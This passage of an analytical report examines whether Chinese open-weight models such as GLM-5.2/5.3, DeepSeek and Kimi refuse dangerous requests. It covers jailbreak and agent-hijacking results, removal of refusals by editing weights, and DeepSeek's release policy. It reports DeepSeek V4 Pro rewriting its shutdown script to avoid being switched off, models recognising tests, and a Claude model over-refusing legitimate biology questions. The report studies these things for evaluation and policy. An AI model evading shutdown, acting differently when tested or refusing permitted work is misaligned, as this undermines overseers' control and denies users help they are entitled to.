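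The developers could settle whether they filtered hazardous data by publishing what they removed and comparing small models trained with and without the filter. Outsiders could test the published models for the uneven knowledge that EleutherAI's filtered models showed. If a large Chinese model were strong in cell biology and immunology but unexpectedly weak on dangerous viruses, and stayed weak after someone removed its refusals, that would be good evidence of filtering.

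## Whether the released models refuse dangerous requests

Outsiders can measure a model's refusals more directly than its developer's filtering, because they only have to send it requests and grade the answers. US and British government bodies, a rival company and nonprofit groups have tested Chinese open-weight models this way. The newer models refuse most openly criminal requests. Their resistance to jailbreaks varies, and some will do much the same work if the user doesn't state a malicious purpose.

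### How testers measure refusal

A tester first sends a model requests it should decline, without disguising them, to measure how often it answers someone who isn't trying to get around its training. The tester then sends the same requests with a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks are public, so a model that answers when jailbroken offers little protection even against people with no special skill.

Many answers fall between a refusal and real help. A model may decline but include a few useful pointers, or agree but give only generalities. Testers can grade an answer for compliance (whether the model attempted the request), detail (how much relevant material it gave) and accuracy (whether the material is correct). Compliance is the easiest to grade, and testers often use another language model to do it. Grading accuracy requires a specialist, and even a specialist can't safely check weapon-making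 instructions by following them.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. For example, testers might send the same 100 requests to two models and compare the answers with a checklist of relevant points. Model A answers 60 requests, but its answers are vague and contain on average only 10% of the points. Model B answers 20, with 70% of the points. Model A looks much worse on compliance, but across all 100 requests it supplies 6% of the points and Model B supplies 14%. If a specialist then found that half of Model B's points were wrong, the two models would have supplied about the same amount of correct information.

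### DeepSeek's models in 2025

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, ran an early test of DeepSeek's R1. It used an automated jailbreaking method with 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal activities. R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models resisted at least some. With only 50 requests, R1's true refusal rate under this attack could have been as high as about 6%.

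On 30 September 2025, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a broader evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compares DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of "overtly malicious requests", compared with 8% for the American models. NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

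The published descriptions do not support reading the 94% figure as a finding about weapons. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists phishing, steps for making malware and "other restricted uses". The last phrase could include chemical or biological weapons, but neither TechRepublic nor NIST's summary names them. The result is better evidence that the models will help with crime, especially online, than that they will help with weapons. TechRepublic also gives slightly different ranges, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones.

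NIST's summary gives no rate for the same requests without the jailbreak, so it does not show how much the jailbreak added. DeepSeek's own test of the original R1 allows a rough comparison, though it used different requests. Without a guardrail or a jailbreak, R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the questions. The gap between the two results suggests that R1's refusal training had some effect on direct requests and that a common jailbreak removed most of it.

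NIST's summary also reports that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In this kind of attack, called agent hijacking, an outsider turns the model against its user, so it is a different danger from the one in the refusal tests, where the user means harm.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

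CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Its refusal tests also covered DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus. Z.ai had not published any results of its own on safeguards.

CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests about planning attacks, building malicious code, sabotage and evading common defenses. Much of this work can be legitimate, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It sent the requests directly, then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the results for whichever worked best. CAISI used language models to grade whether each answer complied fully, and also measured the percentage of each question's relevant keywords that appeared in the answer.

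GLM-5.2 fully complied with a low percentage of these requests, with or without the jailbreak. The best jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed. Measuring only compliance would miss this loss of detail, because a jailbroken model can answer without saying anything useful.

With only 30 requests, chance can affect which jailbreak looks best. If each of the 30 jailbreaks had a true success rate of 10% on such requests, and their results were independent, the one with the best score would appear to work on about 22%. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking tests by using a separate set of cases to choose the attacks, but it does not describe doing so here. Any such error would make a model look easier to jailbreak than it is, so this does not undermine GLM-5.2's good result.

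The biology results were less favorable. GLM-5.2 answered many sensitive questions without a jailbreak. It answered them less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. As with hacking, jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI concluded that the model appeared moderately robust to public jailbreaks in both subjects.

CAISI states that its biology test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so an answer could use the expected terms and still describe the work wrongly. The Chinese models tested in 2025 were poor at finding faults in experiments, which is where a novice most needs help, and a detailed answer from GLM-5.2 might also fail there. CAISI's result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 discusses sensitive biology more readily than competing American models, but not how much its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

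CAISI designed the hacking requests to be openly malicious, but it calls the biology questions only "sensitive". It has not published the biology questions, so outsiders cannot judge how many a vaccine researcher might reasonably ask.

### Hacking tasks with no stated bad purpose

A model that answers single questions cautiously may be less cautious when it works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a long task. CAISI tested this with 10 tasks from ExploitBench. In each task, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to write a program that exploits the flaw. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a safeguard stopped it, up to 300.

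GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI attributes this to the model's safeguards responding to openly malicious wording, which these tasks lack. Security researchers also build exploits, often to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix. The model cannot reliably distinguish them from criminals who describe the task in the same neutral terms.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) set by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious hacking requests. The two findings about GLM-5.2 are consistent if its refusals usually depend on a request's wording rather than its technical content.

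*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders. The assessment did not cover biology or chemistry.

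The two institutes published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so a serious finding could still have affected the release.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse", but add that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

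Vonk (2026) notes in *Open weights, no brakes*, an independent commentary on the report, that GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways around this refusal, 50 times each, and succeeded in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. With 50 attempts, the 64% result is consistent with a true rate between about 50% and 76%.

The 100% result came from altering the weights, so it does not measure how GLM-5.3 responds to prompts. The comparison with Claude covers only one of the three techniques, the one that succeeded 64% of the time, and Claude refused. The other two could not be tried through Claude's public interface because they require access that Anthropic does not give its customers. Withholding that access is a real safeguard, but it comes from how Anthropic sells the model, not from better refusal training.

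GLM-5.3's refusals matter more than those of earlier open models because it is more capable. By Vonk's account, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, nearly as many as the 56 by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. CAISI's assessment, published 12 days earlier, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. On CAISI's version of the benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts at each task, while Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete exploits.

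Both organizations have an interest in the result. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, whose model is cheaper, and a finding that open weights are dangerous supports Anthropic's choice to keep its weights closed. The US government has reason to present Chinese models as lagging. Vonk points out that Anthropic's concern can be both genuine and convenient.

Z.ai's account of its precautions differs from Anthropic's. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned to strengthen the safeguards during the two weeks before it published the weights. The company also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. According to Vonk, Anthropic does not mention the delay. Vonk thinks both accounts could be true, because Z.ai may have strengthened refusals that were still easy to get around. The identity check would not apply to downloaded copies.

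### How fair the comparisons are

In its refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models as offered to the public, including any hosted guardrails. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding guardrails. CAISI discloses this difference and warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

If Z.ai's hosted service has a guardrail as effective as the one DeepSeek used for R1, its customers may get far fewer answers to sensitive biology questions than CAISI did.

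CAISI's setup is fair for comparing what each release makes available to someone planning to misuse a model. That person can run GLM-5.2 without a guardrail but cannot get GPT-5.5 that way. The setup cannot show whether Z.ai's refusal training is worse than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because the American models' results combine trained refusals with the effects of separate filters.

For its capability tests, CAISI had access to versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the hosted guardrails off but the trained refusals still active. It could have asked these versions the biology questions and published a like-for-like comparison, which would have separated the effect of the guardrails from that of the trained refusals.

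The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, because the American group included gpt-oss, which also has open weights. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights, though this can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights. If gpt-oss took part in the jailbreak test, it complied with at most 12% of requests, the top of the range TechRepublic gives for the American models. In that case, a model can resist a common jailbreak without a guardrail, and the lack of one would not excuse DeepSeek's 94%.

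Testing the same model with and without its guardrail would be more informative. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's own service, where the company's filter was active, and on another company's servers, which ran the official weights with no filter. But K3 reasoned before answering only in the first setup. In the Shanghai laboratory's study, turning off reasoning more than doubled one Qwen model's refusal rate on dangerous biology questions. Any difference between Agarwal's two setups could therefore come from the reasoning as well as the filter.

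CAISI's testing of bare weights cannot explain every poor result. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research group FAR.AI, tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API. It found that the model refused every direct request about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that its safeguards failed almost completely against jailbreaks.

American models also differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaking. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading American models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak attempt, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. CAISI has compared Chinese models only with American models from OpenAI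 and Anthropic, the two companies that did best in FAR.AI's test. A comparison with Grok or Gemini might show a much smaller gap.

CAISI is also part of a government that regards China as a rival. A White House plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and in the 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The same evaluation measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. This rivalry could influence which tests CAISI runs and which results it puts first.

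The findings look less one-sided than the announcement. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests and that none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. DeepSeek's own warning about jailbreaks supports the criticism of R1. Other researchers can download the Chinese models and repeat the public parts of CAISI's work. The biology test is the hardest to check because its questions are private. CAISI has good reasons not to publish questions about dangerous biology, but readers have to trust that it chose them well.

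### When a refusal is the wrong answer

A model that refuses everything could get a perfect score on most refusal tests, but it would be useless to the many people who ask about pathogens because they treat patients, teach or develop vaccines. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and a biology test that counts only answers to sensitive questions can make over-refusal look like good behavior.

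Two British biologists ran into the problem themselves. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking several models about a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. The method breaks open human cells in a patient's sample and destroys their DNA, which makes the DNA of any microbes easier to find. Quick, an expert in the technique, wrote the question and graded the reports. The table shows his grades and the cost of each report, at two settings for how hard the model reasons:

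| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 75% ($0.61) | 85% ($0.99) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% ($0.04) | 85% ($0.05) |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% ($0.30) | 75% ($0.36) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 70% ($0.07) | Not available |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% ($2.15) | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused ($0.02) | Not tested |

Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered with high factual accuracy, and their grades differed mainly because some missed contradictions in the published studies. Constantinides also found Claude's safeguards erratic. In the same week, an Opus model refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

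The test used one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. The biologists do not report hiding the models' names from him. The result is weak evidence of how often each model refuses honest questions in general, but it shows that a refusal by a leading American model can be a plain mistake, and that the Chinese models gave an expert the help he wanted.

In CAISI's biology results, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models, but a well-designed safeguard might allow some of these answers. A tester could find out how many by using both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and reporting the error rate for each. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does not include how often the models refused harmless biology questions.

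Safeguards that block dangerous requests can also turn away many honest users, which makes it hard to decide when to use them. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a sensitive biology question intends harm, and a safeguard stops 80% of them but also turns away 20% of honest users. Out of a million questions, it would block 80 dangerous ones and about 200,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 2,500 legitimate questions for each dangerous one. A developer could still think this worthwhile, because a single successful biological attack could kill a great many people, while most refused researchers lose only some time. The same safeguard would do little except inconvenience people if it were applied to questions whose answers are in any textbook.

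A refusal by one company prevents less harm when another company's open model will answer. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers whose field Claude treats as risky to find a backup model, and the Chinese models are cheap and work well. A person with bad intentions can follow the same advice. Honest researchers are no worse off than before if they can switch just as easily. Because users can switch, a Chinese developer's decision about which biology questions to refuse affects people who would otherwise have used Claude or ChatGPT.

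### Models that recognize a test

All these results reflect ordinary use only if the models treat testers like any other user. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect evaluations, so those two models may respond differently outside of tests. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 examined both its refusals and its awareness of being tested.

Models can often recognize refusal tests easily. Few real criminals would state their purpose as plainly as it is stated in CAISI's 30 hacking requests, and a list of blunt, unrelated requests looks like a test. ExploitBench is public and uses flaws that engineers have already fixed. Anthropic ran its tests in a simulated world, which a capable model may recognize as artificial.

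A model that refuses more when it detects a test will look safer than it is. But a model may also look more dangerous than it is if it treats a simulated attack as having no real victim and goes ahead, even though it would refuse to attack a real company. Detecting a test also does not prove that the model acts differently because of it. To establish that, testers would have to compare its answers to requests for the same thing that differ in how realistic they seem.

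Until someone does this for the Chinese models, their refusals of direct requests are the results most in doubt, because those requests are obviously artificial and the models may have recognized them as tests. This is a weaker objection to CAISI's biology result. A model that behaved better when it recognized a test should have refused more of the sensitive questions, but GLM-5.2 still answered many more of them than the American models did.

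## What remains when the refusals are removed

Most of the refusal tests described so far used models with unmodified weights. Someone who has downloaded a model can change its weights so that it no longer refuses, and the modified model keeps nearly all of its knowledge.

### Why the refusals come out and the knowledge stays

Refusal training changes a model much less than pretraining does, and the refusals it produces work in much the same way whether a request concerns a poison or a fraud. Researchers have traced much of this refusal behavior to one fairly simple pattern in a model's internal activity. Someone with the weights can suppress that pattern and leave the model's knowledge of chemistry intact.

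A small amount of further training has a similar effect. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, tested both approaches and concluded that neither takes much computing power.

They also found that developers can remove refusals by accident. After the group trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on just 50 harmless conversations, the model answered 97% of a set of dangerous biology requests, up from 21%. A company that adapts an open model for its customers could therefore remove its refusals unintentionally and then publish the result. More than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen are in circulation, and some have probably lost their refusals this way.

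A developer that learns of such a weakness after publishing the weights can release a better version, but it cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also points out that legitimate users value this permanence, because no company can alter or discontinue a model they depend on.

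Closed models have weak refusals too, but their developers can fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing an early version of OpenAI's model with its hosted biology filters off. In a test about evading biosecurity screening, the model rarely refused requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. If OpenAI had already published the early version's weights, anyone could have kept using it.

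### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between a model as released and the same model without its refusals. Measuring it directly would mean asking the model for real help with weapons and having experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no suitable set of questions and thought publishing one would be a serious security risk, so they combined two indirect measures.

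For knowledge, they used the multiple-choice questions in WMDP. They took whichever option the model considered most likely, so that a refusal could not hide what it knew. For willingness, they had one language model write openly dangerous requests, including 283 about biological weapons, and had another judge whether each answer complied. They then multiplied the two results:

estimated dangerous ability = share of WMDP questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests answered

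The group tested models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families. The table gives the biology results in percent. The group suppressed the refusal pattern in every model listed except the largest Llama. Suppression did not work well on that model, so the group retrained it on a small set of harmful conversations.

| Model | WMDP biology, as released | WMDP biology, refusals removed | Requests answered, as released | Requests answered, refusals removed |
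|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67 | 65 | 75 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 74 | 43 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81 | 81 | 20 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 | 84 | 21 | 98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 56 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 66 | 3 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 74 | 0 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 82 | 18 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 85 | 3 | 80 |

Knowledge rises steadily with model size in both families, and removing the refusals barely affects it. No model in the table lost more than two points. The models answer far more of the requests once the refusals are removed, except for the smallest Qwen model, which already answered most of them.

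As released, Qwen2.5-72B answered about 59 of the 283 biological requests. With its refusals removed, it answered about 277 and still got 84% of the WMDP questions right. Multiplying the WMDP score by the share of requests answered gives an estimated dangerous ability of 0.84 × 0.21 = 0.176 before removal and 0.84 × 0.98 = 0.823 after, a safety gap of about 0.65. The altered model answered harmless trivia questions as well as the original, at 97%. In chemistry, the share of dangerous requests answered rose from 20% to 99%, while the WMDP score fell from 64% to 62%.

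Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. The table supports this only in part. For Qwen, the gap grows from about 0.10 in the 1.5B model to 0.65 in the 32B model and then stays level. For Llama, it peaks at about 0.73 in the 8B model, which refused everything as released. A small gap can also result from weak refusals, which are the main reason for the small gap in the smallest Qwen model in the table. The ability left after refusals are removed is therefore more informative for judging a download than the size of the gap.

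The measure has other weaknesses. It may be too high because WMDP's questions are harmless in themselves, and a model that can answer them may be worse at answering dangerous ones. Guessing also inflates it, because a model that knew no biology would still score about 0.25 once it answered every request. The judge checked whether the answers complied, but not whether a specialist would find them correct. These problems make 0.823 a poor estimate of how much Qwen2.5-72B could help a weapon maker, but they do not undermine the finding that the model kept its knowledge after its refusals were removed.

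### A Chinese problem or an open-weight problem?

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size and score about the same on WMDP's biology questions. As released, Llama answered almost none of the dangerous biology requests, while Qwen answered 43%. With their refusals removed, Llama answered 98% and Qwen 99%. Meta's refusal training was clearly better at stopping people who used the model as released, but it made almost no difference against anyone willing to modify it.

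Not every Llama model refused more than its Chinese counterpart. Llama 3.1 70B, as released, answered 39% of the biological requests, nearly twice the share for Qwen2.5-72B. On this evidence, easily removed refusals are a problem for open-weight models in general, though a study of two families cannot show that all of them are equally easy to alter. The models date from 2024, and their developers had not built in safeguards designed to survive tampering. Earlier research cited in the study had found such safeguards fairly brittle.

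More recent evidence supports this. In Anthropic's hacking tests of GLM-5.3, altering the weights was the only technique that bypassed the refusals every time.

In 2025, both American and Chinese developers disclosed little about the risks of altered models. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed CBRN risks in its Llama models but published neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba's short safety evaluation of Qwen2.5 covered crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers later trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and compared the result with other models, according to Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of their study.

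This makes a good refusal score less reassuring. CAISI left the trained refusals in place in GLM-5.2 and in every model it compared with it. It writes that its results "provide a lower bound" because they measure how easily someone could misuse the models through prompts alone. GLM-5.2's moderate resistance to jailbreaks was therefore measured only on the unaltered model. Even unaltered models may offer little resistance. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

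Refusal training still has some value in an open model because it works on people who never think of altering the weights and on customers of companies that host the official version. But once one skilled person removes the refusals and shares the altered copy, others need no particular skill to use it.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without its guardrail

Someone who downloads a model also loses the hosted guardrail. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), commissioned by DeepSeek, shows how much difference this makes for the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. It appeared in late November, more than three months after the model's release. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to revise or veto the findings. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page report on 36 evaluations, covering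 hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control.

The most widely reported result came from a test of whether the model would let itself be switched off. V4 Pro worked in an environment containing a script that would shut it down when a task was done (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without the guardrail and 12% with it.

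These percentages are weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. Faisal reports that the model showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test in 80% of the unguarded runs, and Concordia AI itself urges caution in interpreting the result. Comparing the two figures is more useful than looking at either alone, because the same model behaved much worse without DeepSeek's guardrail, which downloaded copies lack.

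Concordia AI's jailbreak results are more relevant to weapons than the shutdown test, which has little to do with them. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. The guardrail improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. A downloaded copy of V4 Pro lacks the guardrail, so it loses the most protection against jailbreaks in biology, where successful misuse could kill the most people.

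Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. In biology, it still beat the human baselines on some tests. It might also make some dual-use tasks easier for people who lack the knowledge, including laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Troubleshooting was a weakness of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, so V4 Pro may have improved on it. Le Monde Informatique notes that the results do not establish that V4 Pro could help at every stage of developing a biological weapon. In chemistry, the model had substantial knowledge but trailed the strongest models tested in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds.

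Concordia AI accessed V4 Pro through an API and did not alter its weights, so the model's trained refusals were presumably active throughout. The unguarded results therefore show how the model behaves as downloaded, without modification. They are another lower bound for deliberate misuse, and the FAR.AI study suggests that removing the remaining protection would take few resources.

DeepSeek's rule is to test models without the hosted guardrail before publishing their weights, but these tests may leave the trained refusals in place. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the rule but does not mention removing the refusals. Testing without either safeguard is feasible. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without any biological safeguards, although it had no plans to publish the weights.

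Companies that run V4 Pro on their own servers can add a guardrail. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". Adding a guardrail makes sense for a hospital or a bank, but a person who wants help with a weapon will not install one.

### What this means for filtering

Removing a model's refusals gives a user access only to the knowledge the model already contains. In the FAR.AI measure, a model's estimated dangerous ability cannot exceed its WMDP score, even if it never refuses. If Qwen2.5-72B had contained no more hazardous biology knowledge than EleutherAI's filtered model, which scored 41%, removing its refusals would have raised its estimated ability to about 0.40 instead of 0.82, and much of that 0.40 would have come from guessable questions.

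Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data is also a more durable protection for open-weight models than training them to refuse, because it takes far more effort to undo. Dombrowski and colleagues made Qwen2.5-72B answer nearly every dangerous request without any further training, while EleutherAI's filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after long retraining on the relevant biology.

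Filtering is more durable than refusals, but it can be undone. Someone with enough suitable papers and computing power could teach a filtered model what its developer left out, though choosing those papers takes some of the expertise they want from the model.

It is easier to put the missing information in the prompt, as EleutherAI's test with abstracts showed, and a model with a search tool might find a suitable paper by itself. Filtering therefore protects most against novices who don't know what to look for, and least against trained biologists who already have the literature and want help applying it.

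Data filtering is also better suited to biology and chemistry than to hacking. A developer can try to remove papers on dangerous pathogens and keep the rest of biology, but a model's ability to exploit software flaws comes largely from the general programming ability that customers pay for. If the concern is hacking and anyone can remove the refusals, the developer's main remaining safeguard is to delay publishing the weights or withhold them.

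## How a developer decides whether to publish weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights, so it has to judge the danger before it publishes. It can compare the new model with what people can already get, or set a maximum level of danger for any release.

### Marginal risk and red lines

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what other available models and sources already make possible. Suppose a new model could help a novice with one difficult laboratory step, but three downloadable models already do this equally well. The total danger may be serious, but the new release adds little to it. A developer that follows a marginal-risk rule may therefore publish the weights.

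A red line is a level of danger beyond which a developer will not publish a model's weights, even if a rival has already released an equally capable model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends a similar approach, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not in place.

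A developer can measure marginal risk by running the same tests on several models. Applying a red line is harder, because the developer has to judge what the model would enable someone to do in the real world, and test scores are a poor guide to that.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's policy combines the two approaches. On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page summary of its rules on systemic risk. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes the rules as an internal framework for a model's whole life cycle. The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It has no separate area for nuclear and radiological weapons, the other two CBRN categories.

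DeepSeek approves hosted services and open weights separately, so a model cleared for hosted use is not automatically cleared for download. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, before either kind of release its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to use that ability, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

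A model's own tendencies matter a great deal for loss of control but less for weapons, where a human user supplies the harmful intent and can remove a downloaded model's refusals.

For each risk area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, then assigns a level:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
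|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, applies safeguards, considers a phased release and obtains the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the committee approves |

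Every candidate for open release, whatever its level, also undergoes tests without the hosted guardrails, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. This gives evaluators some protection from pressure to meet a launch date, but the company still makes the final decision itself.

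Future model cards must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish. If DeepSeek follows this rule, readers will no longer have to guess whether it considered chemical and biological risks before a release.

### An invented model in four risk areas

Suppose DeepSeek is considering the release of a model called Egret, and its evaluators can sum up ability in each area as a score out of 100. The real policy has no such scale, but the numbers show how the comparison works:

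| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Egret | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 72 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 70 | 71 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 44 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 52 | 40 | L2 |

The reference model can differ from row to row, since the best open model at hacking may not be the best at biology. Egret averages about 57 across the four areas, well below the closed models' 66, so an overall ranking would hide its lead in biology. DeepSeek therefore assigns a level for each area separately.

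Whether DeepSeek can publish Egret's weights depends on the chemical and biological result. DeepSeek would have to show a safety margin between the remaining risk and its red line, without counting the guardrail, because people who download the weights won't have it. It could still offer Egret through its website if the guardrail reduced the risk enough.

The result would depend on how testers evaluated the closed models. If a tester counted a closed model's refusals as wrong answers, that model's reference score would be too low, and Egret would reach L3 sooner. This error would make DeepSeek more cautious, but it would also make the levels less meaningful.

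### What the policy leaves open

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). None of the press accounts cited here mentions filtering the training data.

Removing capabilities could include filtering training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, groups filtering with unlearning in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Unlearning trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge. But DeepSeek would remove capabilities after testing a trained model, when filtering would mean repeating much of pretraining. Unlearning would take less compute but, judging from EleutherAI's experiments, would be less durable. A developer that wants the option of filtering has to plan for it before it has any test results.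 By contrast, a sample safety framework from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR names training data filtering among its safeguards (METR, 2025, revised in November).

ChinaTechNews notes that the policy sets no numerical thresholds and leaves these decisions to experts. DeepSeek also does not promise to release its safety-margin analyses in full, so it could state in a future model card that a model stayed below a red line without showing how close it came. Numerical thresholds would still require judgment, but they would help outsiders see whether DeepSeek applied the same standard to each release.

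DeepSeek has kept such results to itself before. According to DIGITIMES, the South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the company had evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The scope and timing of the evaluations remained unknown. Sarah Sun, who directs an AI governance nonprofit in Singapore, said Chinese companies are discreet about risk assessments, whereas American companies publish theirs and use them to support fundraising.

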